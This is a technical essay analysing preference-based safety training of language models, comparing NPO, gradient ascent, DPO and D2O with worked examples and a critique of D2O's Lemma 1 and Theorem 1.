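$$-\log \sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\hat r_\theta(x, y_l)}\big) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

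The last step is to write out the implicit reward. The loss involves only the rejected answer. It starts at log 2, about 0.69, and approaches zero as the policy's probability for that answer approaches zero.

Duan and colleagues derive this loss to show why a different method is needed. About a month after Duan and colleagues first posted their paper, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed the same loss, multiplied by the constant $2/\beta$, as a method in its own right in *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO). They designed it for unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if certain texts had never been in its training data. NPO treats each of those texts as a rejected answer.

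The usual method before NPO was gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of a text, and gradient ascent lowers it. The two gradients differ only by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

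$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

The table shows how the weight changes as the policy's probability for the text falls relative to the reference model's.

| Policy's probability ÷ reference model's | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
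| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | below 10⁻¹⁹ |

(In a 200-token answer, a ratio of 10⁻²⁰ requires a drop of only about 21% in the probability of each token.) Gradient ascent gives a text the same weight in its updates however unlikely the text has become. Its loss has no lower limit, so making the text less likely always reduces the loss further. NPO's loss can't fall below zero, and its updates shrink as the text becomes unlikely. At very small values of $\beta$, they shrink so late that NPO turns into gradient ascent.

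As a simplified example, suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a text by 1, and each step of NPO lowers it by $W$. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO lowers it by about 29 after 100 steps and about 53 after 1,000, compared with 100 and 1,000 for gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Under gradient ascent, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the drift is slower but doesn't stop.

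They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference (a p-value above 0.05) between the resulting model's outputs and those of a model trained without those authors.

When the model had to forget 1% of the texts, gradient ascent did best at its sixth update and then quickly got worse. At 5% and 10%, it never passed. The model began to produce repeated words and gibberish, even on subjects it was supposed to remember. Zhang and colleagues call this *catastrophic collapse*. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the texts to be remembered.

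The extra training also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. Their best results therefore depend on positive examples. Unlearning is also an easier goal than safety training, because a fluent but false biography counts as a success on TOFU, while a chatbot that replaces one set of harmful instructions with another has still failed. Duan and colleagues found the NPO loss on its own much weaker than D2O.

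### Where the removed probability goes

When a gradient update lowers the probability of a rejected answer, it doesn't spread the lost probability over the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities.

Take the case of one-token answers. A model gives each token a raw score, or *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token $y$ with a step of size $\eta$ changes the logits as follows:

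$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

The other tokens each gain in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$, applied directly to the logits of four possible answers.

| Answer | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
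| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Rejecting A, the most likely answer, makes all the others more likely. Rejecting D, which was already unlikely, lowers D's probability by only 0.04 but raises A's by 0.11. The other 0.07 comes from B and C, which nobody rejected. Repeating such updates concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely. The researchers Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it for gradient ascent and notes that such updates occur in unlearning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

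The weights in DPO and NPO offer limited protection here because they depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. An answer that was unlikely from the start still gets full weight at the beginning of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, traces squeezing under DPO to these "easy negatives". The loss on a pair with an easy negative is small, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain large and noisy. Harmful answers written by people or other models may often be easy negatives for a model that already behaves fairly well.

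A real model also shares its weights across prompts, so the effect spreads. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's formula for what one training step on prompt $x$ does to the model's answer to another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network's weights link the two prompts. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. If the link is strong, rejecting an answer to one prompt has a similar effect on the other. This is useful when $x'$ is a rewording of the same dangerous request, but a problem when $x'$ is a harmless question that resembles it.

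Pairing each rejected answer with a preferred one doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because DPO can make both less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. They asked three models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained each with DPO to prefer one reply over another. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.) When models were trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but mostly to other spellings of the same word.

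They explain this geometrically. A model represents each token as a vector, and DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In an invented example, the first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0.2, −1), because the disagreement the two replies share mostly cancels and leaves a small component towards agreement. The inner product of this difference with "Yes" is 0.2, and with "No" it is −0.2, so the update favours "Yes" over the preferred reply, "No".

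For longer answers, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal representations to score how similar the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are. Training on pairs with high scores led to the largest falls in the probability of preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was a poor predictor of these falls.

They then tested whether this could undermine safety training. They took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most unsafe prompts, and sampled two answers per prompt. Refusals were always preferred to answers that complied, and a reward model ranked the two answers when both refused or both complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Although the DPO training was meant only to make the models refuse, it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4%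 to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on new prompts.

This result is relevant to PKU-SafeRLHF, where 63% of the pairs contain either two safe or two unsafe answers. It gives some support to training only on answers marked as unsafe, because such training never lowers the probability of a refusal that was rejected in favour of another refusal. But it also suggests that the approved answers can be kept if the pairs are chosen differently or the training is changed. Refusal rates rose when Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, as measured using the model. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the fall in refusal rates, though it raised them by less. The statistics that Duan and colleagues use to argue against approved answers could equally support choosing pairs that differ more.

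### When learning from mistakes is enough

Training on failures alone seems to work well in some settings. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies negative sample reinforcement, in which a model attempts problems and training penalises its wrong attempts without rewarding the correct ones. According to Cheng, the method matches two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and AIME, although those algorithms also reward correct attempts.

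Two things are different from training on a fixed set of harmful texts. The wrong attempts come from the current model, so they are answers it is actually likely to give, and a program can check every answer against the known solution. Together these change the mathematics. If training penalises each wrong attempt equally, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is wrong}]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong}) = -\nabla_\theta P(\text{correct})$$

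The first equality holds because $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla \pi_\theta$, so the average is the sum of the gradients of the wrong answers' probabilities. The second holds because every answer is either wrong or correct. On average, then, penalising wrong attempts is the same as rewarding correct ones. Any advantage of one over the other must come from the limited number of samples or from the adjustments that practical algorithms make.

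The formula also shows why this kind of training is less prone to collapse. The training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, which cannot go below zero, and a wrong answer stops causing updates once the model stops giving it. A harmful text in a fixed dataset keeps being used in training however unlikely it has become. If the model replaces one wrong answer to a mathematics problem with another, the checker will reject that one too, whereas nobody has judged the answers that replace the harmful texts in a fixed dataset.

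Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied what the penalties contribute during training. They collected the answers a model gives at the end of training, then measured whether each update at earlier stages moved the model towards those answers. With NPO on the 5% version of TOFU, the updates moved Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters towards their final answers throughout training. Training on rejected texts alone can therefore move a model in a consistent direction. The test doesn't show that the direction is good, because a model that steadily degraded into gibberish would also pass.

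In DPO, the rejected answers had a different effect. On prompts like those in training, most of the model's movement towards its final answers came from the preferred answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected answers first moved the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly counteracted the rewards, which may help the model to keep trying alternatives. Results from one of these settings therefore don't reliably predict what rejected answers do in another.

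Most of the methods that Cheng cites as evidence that negative feedback is sufficient also have some other source of guidance. NPO did best when it was also given texts to remember, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from approved answers as well as rejected ones. Cheng also cites an unlearning method from 2023 that reportedly matched the safety of RLHF with 2% of the computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, that method combines gradient ascent with training on uninformative replies and a penalty for drifting from the original model on other data. D2O takes only rejected answers from people, but it also moves the model towards answers that the model has written itself.

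## How does Distributional Dispreference Optimization work?

For each prompt, D2O uses one answer that people rejected and several *self-samples*, answers that the model or an earlier version of it wrote. Training raises the average implicit reward of the self-samples relative to that of the rejected answer. Duan and colleagues base this on Lemma 1, their formula for the reward of a whole distribution.

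### Lemma 1

The lemma begins with a target, the distribution over answers that a developer would like the model to have. With the prompt left out to keep the formulas short, it is

$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r^*(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $r^*$ is the true reward. The target is the best policy under the RLHF objective. Duan and colleagues stated this in the lemma in the first version of their paper, but only in the appendix in the revised version.

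The policy should match $p$, and people should like $p$ better than the dispreferred distribution $\mu$. With $\phi$ for how much people like a distribution, the two requirements become one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \big[\phi(p) - \phi(\mu)\big]$$

The KL divergence is smallest when the policy equals $p$, so $p$ is the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Solving the target for the reward, as in DPO, gives the log-ratio $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus the constant $\beta \log Z$. Duan and colleagues then define $\phi(\pi)$ as the average reward of answers drawn from $\pi$. Substituting the recovered reward gives the average log-ratio that serves as the distributional reward, plus the same constant. They omit the constant because it is the same for every distribution and cancels in any comparison.

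Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request: a refusal, a neutral reply that changes the subject, and harmful instructions. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −2, and $\beta$ is 1. The target probabilities are then about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.05. The logs of the ratios between the target and the original model are 0.84, −0.16 and −2.16. These are the true rewards minus $\log Z$, which is about 0.16. Their average over the target is 0.45. If $\mu$ contains only the harmful answer, its distributional reward is −2.16. The gap between this and the target's average is about 2.60, the same as the gap between the true averages of 0.60 and −2.

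### What the lemma leaves to assumption

The constraint has no effect on the solution. The target $p$, the true reward and $\mu$ are all fixed, so training cannot change $\phi(p) - \phi(\mu)$. The constraint is also easy to satisfy. Giving more probability to high-reward answers never lowers the average reward, so $\phi(p)$ exceeds $\phi(\mu)$ whenever the rejected answers are worse on average than the original model's own answers.

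Khalifa and colleagues use a method in which a constraint shapes the target. They distinguish meeting a constraint from maximising a reward minus a KL penalty, which doesn't explicitly aim to meet one. Lemma 1 is closer to the second approach.

To get an objective that a developer can train on, Duan and colleagues put the policy in place of the target and maximise

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

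This equals the gap in true reward once the policy has reached the target. Before that, the log-ratio gives only the policy's implicit reward, which may be far from the true one. DPO makes the same substitution but fits the implicit reward to people's choices, while D2O assumes that $\pi$ should be preferred.

Read literally, the objective's first term is also strange. It is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the original model, so maximising it would push the policy away from the original model in any direction, good or bad. D2O avoids this by treating the self-samples as fixed texts, so the gradient includes the effect of the weights on the probabilities of these texts, but not on which texts the model would generate.

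In the last step, Duan and colleagues put the average rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula "by replacing the variables". They stipulate this step, which Lemma 1 does not imply. The step gives D2O a loss of the same form as DPO's, which makes it possible to compare the two in the paper's Theorem 1.

### The loss

The loss for D2O is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\, \frac{\ell_{-}(y_1) + \dots + \ell_{-}(y_K)}{K} - \alpha\, \ell_{+}(y_l)$$

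Here $\ell_{-}(y)$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for $y$ to that of the reference model $\pi_{-}$, and $\ell_{+}(y)$ is the same log ratio with $\pi_{+}$ as the reference model.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y_l$ | A prompt and an answer that people rejected | One rejected answer per prompt |
| $y_1, \dots, y_K$ | Self-samples for the same prompt | $K = 11$ |
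| $s$ | The distribution that the self-samples come from | Mostly the original model with added instructions |
| $\beta$ | Scale of the self-samples' log-ratios | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | Scale of the rejected answer's log-ratio | 0.1 |
| $\pi_{-}$ | Reference model for the self-samples, ideally a more harmful one | The original model |
| $\pi_{+}$ | Reference model for the rejected answer, ideally a less harmful one | The original model |

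(The paper uses a single symbol, $\pi_r$, both for the original model and for the source of the self-samples. Here $s$ stands for the source, because the difference between the two turns out to matter.)

D2O has two reference models so that $\pi_{-}$ can stay at the original model while $\pi_{+}$ follows the policy as it becomes safer, for example by using the model from the previous pass through the data. Duan and colleagues used the original model for both, for efficiency. Their D2O runs also made only one pass, so there was no model from an earlier pass to use. They tried updating the reference with a slow moving average of the policy, but left this out of the main version, partly because it requires a third model in memory.

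Lemma 1 justifies only one reference model, with $\beta$ on both sides. The other coefficient and reference model come from a separate argument, in which Duan and colleagues reverse the KL penalty on the rejected side to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{+} \,\|\, \pi)$. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives a reward of the form $c - \alpha\, \pi_{+}(y)/\pi(y)$, not the log-ratio reward that they say follows "similarly". The $\alpha$ term is therefore better understood as a design choice. They also drop the constants left over on the two sides. For the log-ratio rewards of Lemma 1, these cancel exactly only if both sides share a reference model and a coefficient. Both conditions hold in the main experiments, so neither problem affects the loss they used there.

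### One rejected answer at a time

The general form of the loss averages over $M$ rejected answers and $K$ self-samples, but Duan and colleagues set $M = 1$, so only the self-samples are averaged inside the sigmoid. Each rejected answer has its own loss, as in DPO, and $\mu$ appears only through the average over the whole dataset.

Suppose a prompt has two rejected answers with implicit rewards of 1 and −1, and the self-samples have an average reward of 0. With $M = 2$, the rejected answers also average 0, and each has a weight of 0.5 in the update. If each rejected answer has its own loss instead, the one that the policy has come to favour has a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27. Separate losses therefore concentrate training on the rejected answers that the policy has moved towards. But if the favoured answer is a good one that an annotator marked as unsafe by mistake, it still has a weight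 of 0.73, because it isn't averaged with the other rejected answer.

The averaging in D2O can therefore smooth out noise among the self-samples, but not noise in the human labels. More rejected answers were probably available, since the training set has 297,394 pairs for 14,016 prompts, or about 21 per prompt. Duan and colleagues chose one pair per prompt at random to make the comparison with other methods fair.

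### The training run

The main experiments start from Alpaca 7B, a 2023 version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Before training with D2O, Duan and colleagues generate 11 answers to each of the 14,016 prompts, or 154,176 in total. Alpaca often complies with dangerous requests, so they put a different instruction before the prompt for each of the 11 answers.

The instructions are adapted from Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Most ask the model to avoid harmful, illegal or biased content. One asks for an answer suitable for children, and another for the tone of a caring friend or therapist. The model samples at a temperature of 1 and chooses each token from the most likely ones that together have a probability of 90%, which allows a fair amount of variety.

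They then remove the instructions for both training and testing. During training, the loss uses the probability of each self-sample given only the question. An answer that Alpaca wrote when asked to avoid harmful content therefore becomes one it should give without that request.

Training makes one pass through the prompts in batches of 32, compared with three passes for DPO. The first 200 steps are a warm-up that uses only the prepared answers. After that, the current policy generates new answers at steps that are powers of two, so the interval between rounds keeps doubling. In each round, two new answers per prompt replace older self-samples. Duan and colleagues also tried sampling every 32 steps, but kept the doubling schedule. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by testing 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each.

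The new answers were probably a tiny share of the total. If a batch contains 32 prompts, one pass takes 438 steps. The powers of two up to 128, counted from the end of the warm-up, give eight rounds of sampling. In the first version of the paper, Duan and colleagues say the new answers replace self-samples in the batch, which would mean 64 new answers per round and 512 in all, or about 0.3% of the prepared answers. The exact figure depends on details the paper doesn't specify, but in the revised version they confirm that they generated most of the samples beforehand because sampling during training was slow.

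### One weight for all the self-samples

The quantity $m$ is the reward margin between the average self-sample and the rejected answer. As in DPO, it sets the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

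The reference models do not appear in the inner bracket because they do not depend on $\theta$. For any one prompt, they can change the size of the update through the weight $\sigma(-m)$, but not its direction.

All $K$ self-samples share this weight. If DPO were instead trained on $K$ separate pairs, each made of one self-sample and the rejected answer, every pair would have its own weight. Suppose two self-samples have implicit rewards of 0.5 and −1.5, and the rejected answer has an implicit reward of 0. The separate pairs would have weights of 0.38 and 0.82, so DPO would push harder towards the second answer, which the policy has become less likely to give. D2O uses the average margin, −0.5, and gives both answers a weight of 0.62.

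The shared weight helps if the answer with −1.5 is a harmful one that Alpaca wrote despite the instructions, since DPO would train the policy most strongly towards it, but hurts if the answer is a good one that the policy has moved away from. D2O cannot distinguish these cases because the self-samples are unlabelled.

Duan and colleagues argue that even if one self-sample is harmful, the others dilute its contribution to the gradient. In the extreme case where one of the 11 self-samples is identical to the rejected answer and $\alpha = \beta$, it cancels one eleventh of the push against that answer.

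In a more general calculation in the first version of the paper, Duan and colleagues assume that a share $\gamma$ of the self-samples come from a distribution of good answers and the rest from $\mu$. If $A$ and $B$ are the average log-ratios of good and dispreferred answers, and the coefficients are left out, the margin shrinks from $A - B$ to $\gamma(A - B)$. The difference between the average gradients shrinks by the same factor. With 60% good samples, the update therefore points in the same direction as with good samples alone but is about 60% as strong, apart from any change in the weight.

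This useful result depends on the harmful self-samples resembling the answers that people rejected. If the model produces a kind of harm that is absent from the rejected answers, the update makes that harm more likely. The first version also claimed that the loss converges during training to the loss for good samples alone. This convergence requires $\gamma$ to approach 1, and the revised version omits the claim.

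### Where the pull comes from

The analysis from here on is not in the paper by Duan and colleagues, though it follows from their loss in a few steps. The KL divergence from the source of the self-samples to the policy is $\mathbb{E}_{s}[\log s(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$, and only the second term depends on $\theta$. With the self-samples as fixed texts, their average gradient is therefore

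$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

An update in this direction moves the policy towards $s$. This half of D2O is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the self-samples, except that the shared weight scales the update for each prompt.

Now suppose that the samples come from the current policy itself. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

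Training a policy to imitate its own answers, good and bad alike, does not move it in any particular direction. With many samples, the self-sample term therefore disappears, leaving only the push against the rejected answer. This is the negative-only training that D2O is supposed to improve on.

With few samples, a little of the term remains because the shared weight depends on the same samples. The weight is slightly larger when the samples are answers that the policy has become less likely to give, and this pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The effect shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. For $K = 11$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ and a weight near 0.5, its coefficient is about 0.0002, compared with 0.05 for the push against the rejected answer.

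Any substantial pull must come from a difference between $s$ and the current policy, which older checkpoints provide. If the original model wrote the samples without instructions, the pull is zero at the first step, when the policy and the original model are the same. It grows as the policy drifts away, which helps hold the policy near its starting point. This fits Duan and colleagues' explanation that self-samples preserve abilities the model already has.

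The other difference comes from the instructions and is present from the start. The instructed model already refuses more often than the policy, and training teaches the policy to behave more like it when given only the question. Training a model to behave as if a missing instruction were present is known as context distillation, and D2O is partly a form of it. Duan and colleagues discuss having a larger model write the self-samples, but consider this out of scope because it could count as distilling the larger model. By the same reasoning, their own version distils the instructed Alpaca.

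The claim that the rejected answers are the only human supervision needs qualifying. D2O also takes positive guidance from people, who wrote the 11 instructions that describe fairly clearly what a good answer should look like. Duan and colleagues call these instructions "principles imbued with human priors" when they describe a rival method that trains only on the instructed samples. Eleven sentences take far less work to produce than 14,000 approved answers, so this may well be a good exchange.

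This also means that fresher samples aren't necessarily better, because the pull weakens as $s$ follows the current policy more closely. Chen and colleagues reach similar practical advice from a different analysis, of IPO and DPO, where people compare the sampled answers. They model repeated rounds of training in which the samples come from a mixture of the current policy and a frozen source, and the reference model may follow the policy. Sampling more from the current policy, or having the reference model follow it more closely, can make the policy oscillate if preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a single answer if they are consistent.

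To test this, Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds for sets of four answers, with preferences constructed from human ratings. The policies became more concentrated, and sometimes almost deterministic, as either kind of feedback increased. A fixed reference model and a frozen source made training more stable. D2O as run has both, so this analysis suggests that it should be relatively stable. However, the simulations used small tables of probabilities, and D2O counts every self-sample as better than the rejected answer without comparing them.

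### An example with three answers

The refusal, the neutral reply and the harmful instructions from the earlier example show what the choice of samples does to an update. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, people have rejected the harmful answer, and $\alpha = \beta$. For a model that chooses one of a few answers according to their logits, the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ with respect to the logits is $e_y - \pi_\theta$, where $e_y$ is a list with 1 for answer $y$ and 0 for the others. Averaging over many self-samples and subtracting the rejected answer's gradient gives

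$$\beta\,(s - \pi_\theta) - \alpha\,(e_{y_l} - \pi_\theta) = \beta\,(s - e_{y_l})$$

The policy cancels. The update points along the sampling distribution minus the harmful answer, which is $(0, 0, 1)$.

If the samples come from the policy itself, $s$ is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the direction is (0.3, 0.3, −0.6), which is the same as the direction $\pi_\theta - e_{y_l}$ in negative-only training. If instructed samples follow (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), the direction is (0.7, 0.25, −0.95), which raises refusals much more than neutral replies and lowers the harmful answer more strongly than in the first case.

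The table shows what happens when a step adds the full value of these numbers to the logits. The last three rows start from a policy that earlier updates have pushed towards neutral replies.

| Policy before | Source of the samples | Change in the logits | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | Current policy | (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) | (0.39, 0.39, 0.21) |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | Instructed model | (0.7, 0.25, −0.95) | (0.53, 0.34, 0.14) |
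| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Current policy | (0.1, 0.8, −0.9) | (0.06, 0.92, 0.02) |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Original model | (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) | (0.11, 0.85, 0.04) |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Instructed model | (0.7, 0.25, −0.95) | (0.16, 0.81, 0.03) |

In the third row, the current policy's samples reproduce the squeezing effect, and refusals become rarer although nobody rejected them. Samples from the original model prevent this because they raise the logits of the refusal and the neutral reply equally, so the ratio of refusals to neutral replies stays at 1 to 8. The harmful answer's probability falls less, since 40% of the original model's samples are harmful. Only the instructed samples make refusals more common relative to neutral replies.

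Although the self-sample half of the loss imitates $s$, the policy doesn't stop when it reaches $s$. Because of the exact cancellation at $\alpha = \beta$, the direction $s - e_{y_l}$ stays the same wherever the policy is, so the logits keep moving. After five steps with instructed samples from the original policy, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0003, and the model refuses more often than the instructed model it learned from. In the long run, it would only refuse. The weight slows this process as it falls, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only from 0.50 to 0.33 over the five steps. If $\beta$ were twice $\alpha$, the same example would settle at 95% refusals and 5% neutral replies. A real run with a small learning rate and one pass through the data may end long before any of this happens.

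Real answers also have many tokens, and the cancellation applies only where the self-samples and the rejected answer share the preceding text. They always share the prompt, so the calculation holds for the first token. But a refusal and a set of harmful instructions soon diverge. Once no self-sample shares the rejected answer's text so far, the direct update to the next token's logits is the same as in negative-only training, including the squeezing. Self-samples can make the model less likely to begin a harmful answer, but if it has already begun one, they affect how it continues only through the network's shared weights.

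## How is the distributional objective bounded by the pairwise one?

D2O averages the implicit rewards of the self-samples and then applies the sigmoid, whereas DPO applies the sigmoid to each pair separately. Duan and colleagues claim in their Theorem 1 that averaging first never gives the lower probability, but this claim holds only under conditions that the theorem omits. A related inequality between the two training losses always holds, and it implies that the D2O loss can be low even when many pairs are badly ranked.

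### Theorem 1 and its proof

Take one answer $y$ from the policy $\pi$ and one answer $y'$ from the dispreferred distribution $\mu$. Their margin is the difference between their rewards, written as log-ratios for the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$m(y, y') = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(m)$ is the chance that a person prefers $y$, as Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO. The inequality in Theorem 1 is

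$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\big] \qquad \text{when } \alpha = \beta$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer the whole distribution $\pi$ to $\mu$, according to the mean-reward comparison. The right side is the average win rate.

The proof starts from the left side, where the sigmoid contains the average log-ratio under $\pi$ minus the average under $\mu$. This equals the average difference over all pairs, $\mathbb{E}[m]$. Moving the sigmoid inside the average changes the equals sign to $\ge$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ and using the same reference model on both sides then turns each term into DPO's pairwise probability. Only this last step requires $\alpha = \beta$.

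Moving the sigmoid inside the average relies on Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, one whose graph bends downwards, the function of an average is at least the average of the function. With the square root, for example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose root is about 2.24, while the average of their roots is 2. For a convex function, whose graph bends upwards, the inequality is reversed.

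### Where the proof fails

The sigmoid is convex below zero and concave above it, so Jensen's inequality gives the claimed direction only if the margins stay positive.

Suppose the margin is 1 or 6 with equal probability. The sigmoid of the mean, σ(3.5), is 0.971, and the average of σ(1) and σ(6) is 0.864, so the theorem's inequality holds. If the margins are −6 and −1 instead, the sigmoid of the mean is 0.029 and the average of the sigmoids is 0.136, so the inequality reverses.

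The theorem cannot hold for every pair of distributions. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, swapping $\pi$ and $\mu$ replaces each probability by one minus itself, which reverses the inequality. If the original inequality held for every pair, the reversed one would too, and the two sides would always be equal.

The inequality can fail even when $\pi$ is better than the rejected answers on average. In the earlier example with an occasional reward of −5, $\pi$ is better by 0.4 on average, but the inequality doesn't hold. The theorem therefore can't be defended just by saying that it concerns a trained policy, which should be better on average.

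In the appendix to the first version of the paper, Duan and colleagues note the missing condition in a different proof: the sigmoid is concave when its input is at least zero. They do not apply this condition to the inequality a few lines earlier, and the revised version drops the proof containing the remark. In March 2026, the paper's record in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, listed no correction, and Duan and colleagues still describe D2O in the abstract as "theoretically an upper bound of the instance-level DPO". Most of the following analysis is not in either version of the paper, but it needs only the definitions of the sigmoid and the losses.

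### When the inequality does hold

If every margin is at least zero, the sigmoid is concave over the whole range and the proof works. This condition is strict because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, including the answers that people rejected. If two rejected answers differ in reward, the model will occasionally write the worse one, and comparing it with the better one gives a negative margin.

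A more realistic condition is that the margins are spread symmetrically around a mean of zero or more. For two margins at equal distances $d$ on either side of a mean $c$, the average of the sigmoids is

$$\frac{\sigma(c+d) + \sigma(c-d)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sinh c}{\cosh c + \cosh d}\right)$$

If $c$ is positive, this falls as $d$ grows, so the average is never higher than its value at $d = 0$, which is $\sigma(c)$. A symmetric distribution is a mixture of such pairs, so the same bound holds. For example, it holds for a normal distribution with a positive mean, even though some of the margins are negative. The danger comes from lopsided distributions with a few disastrous answers, which are a central concern in safety training.

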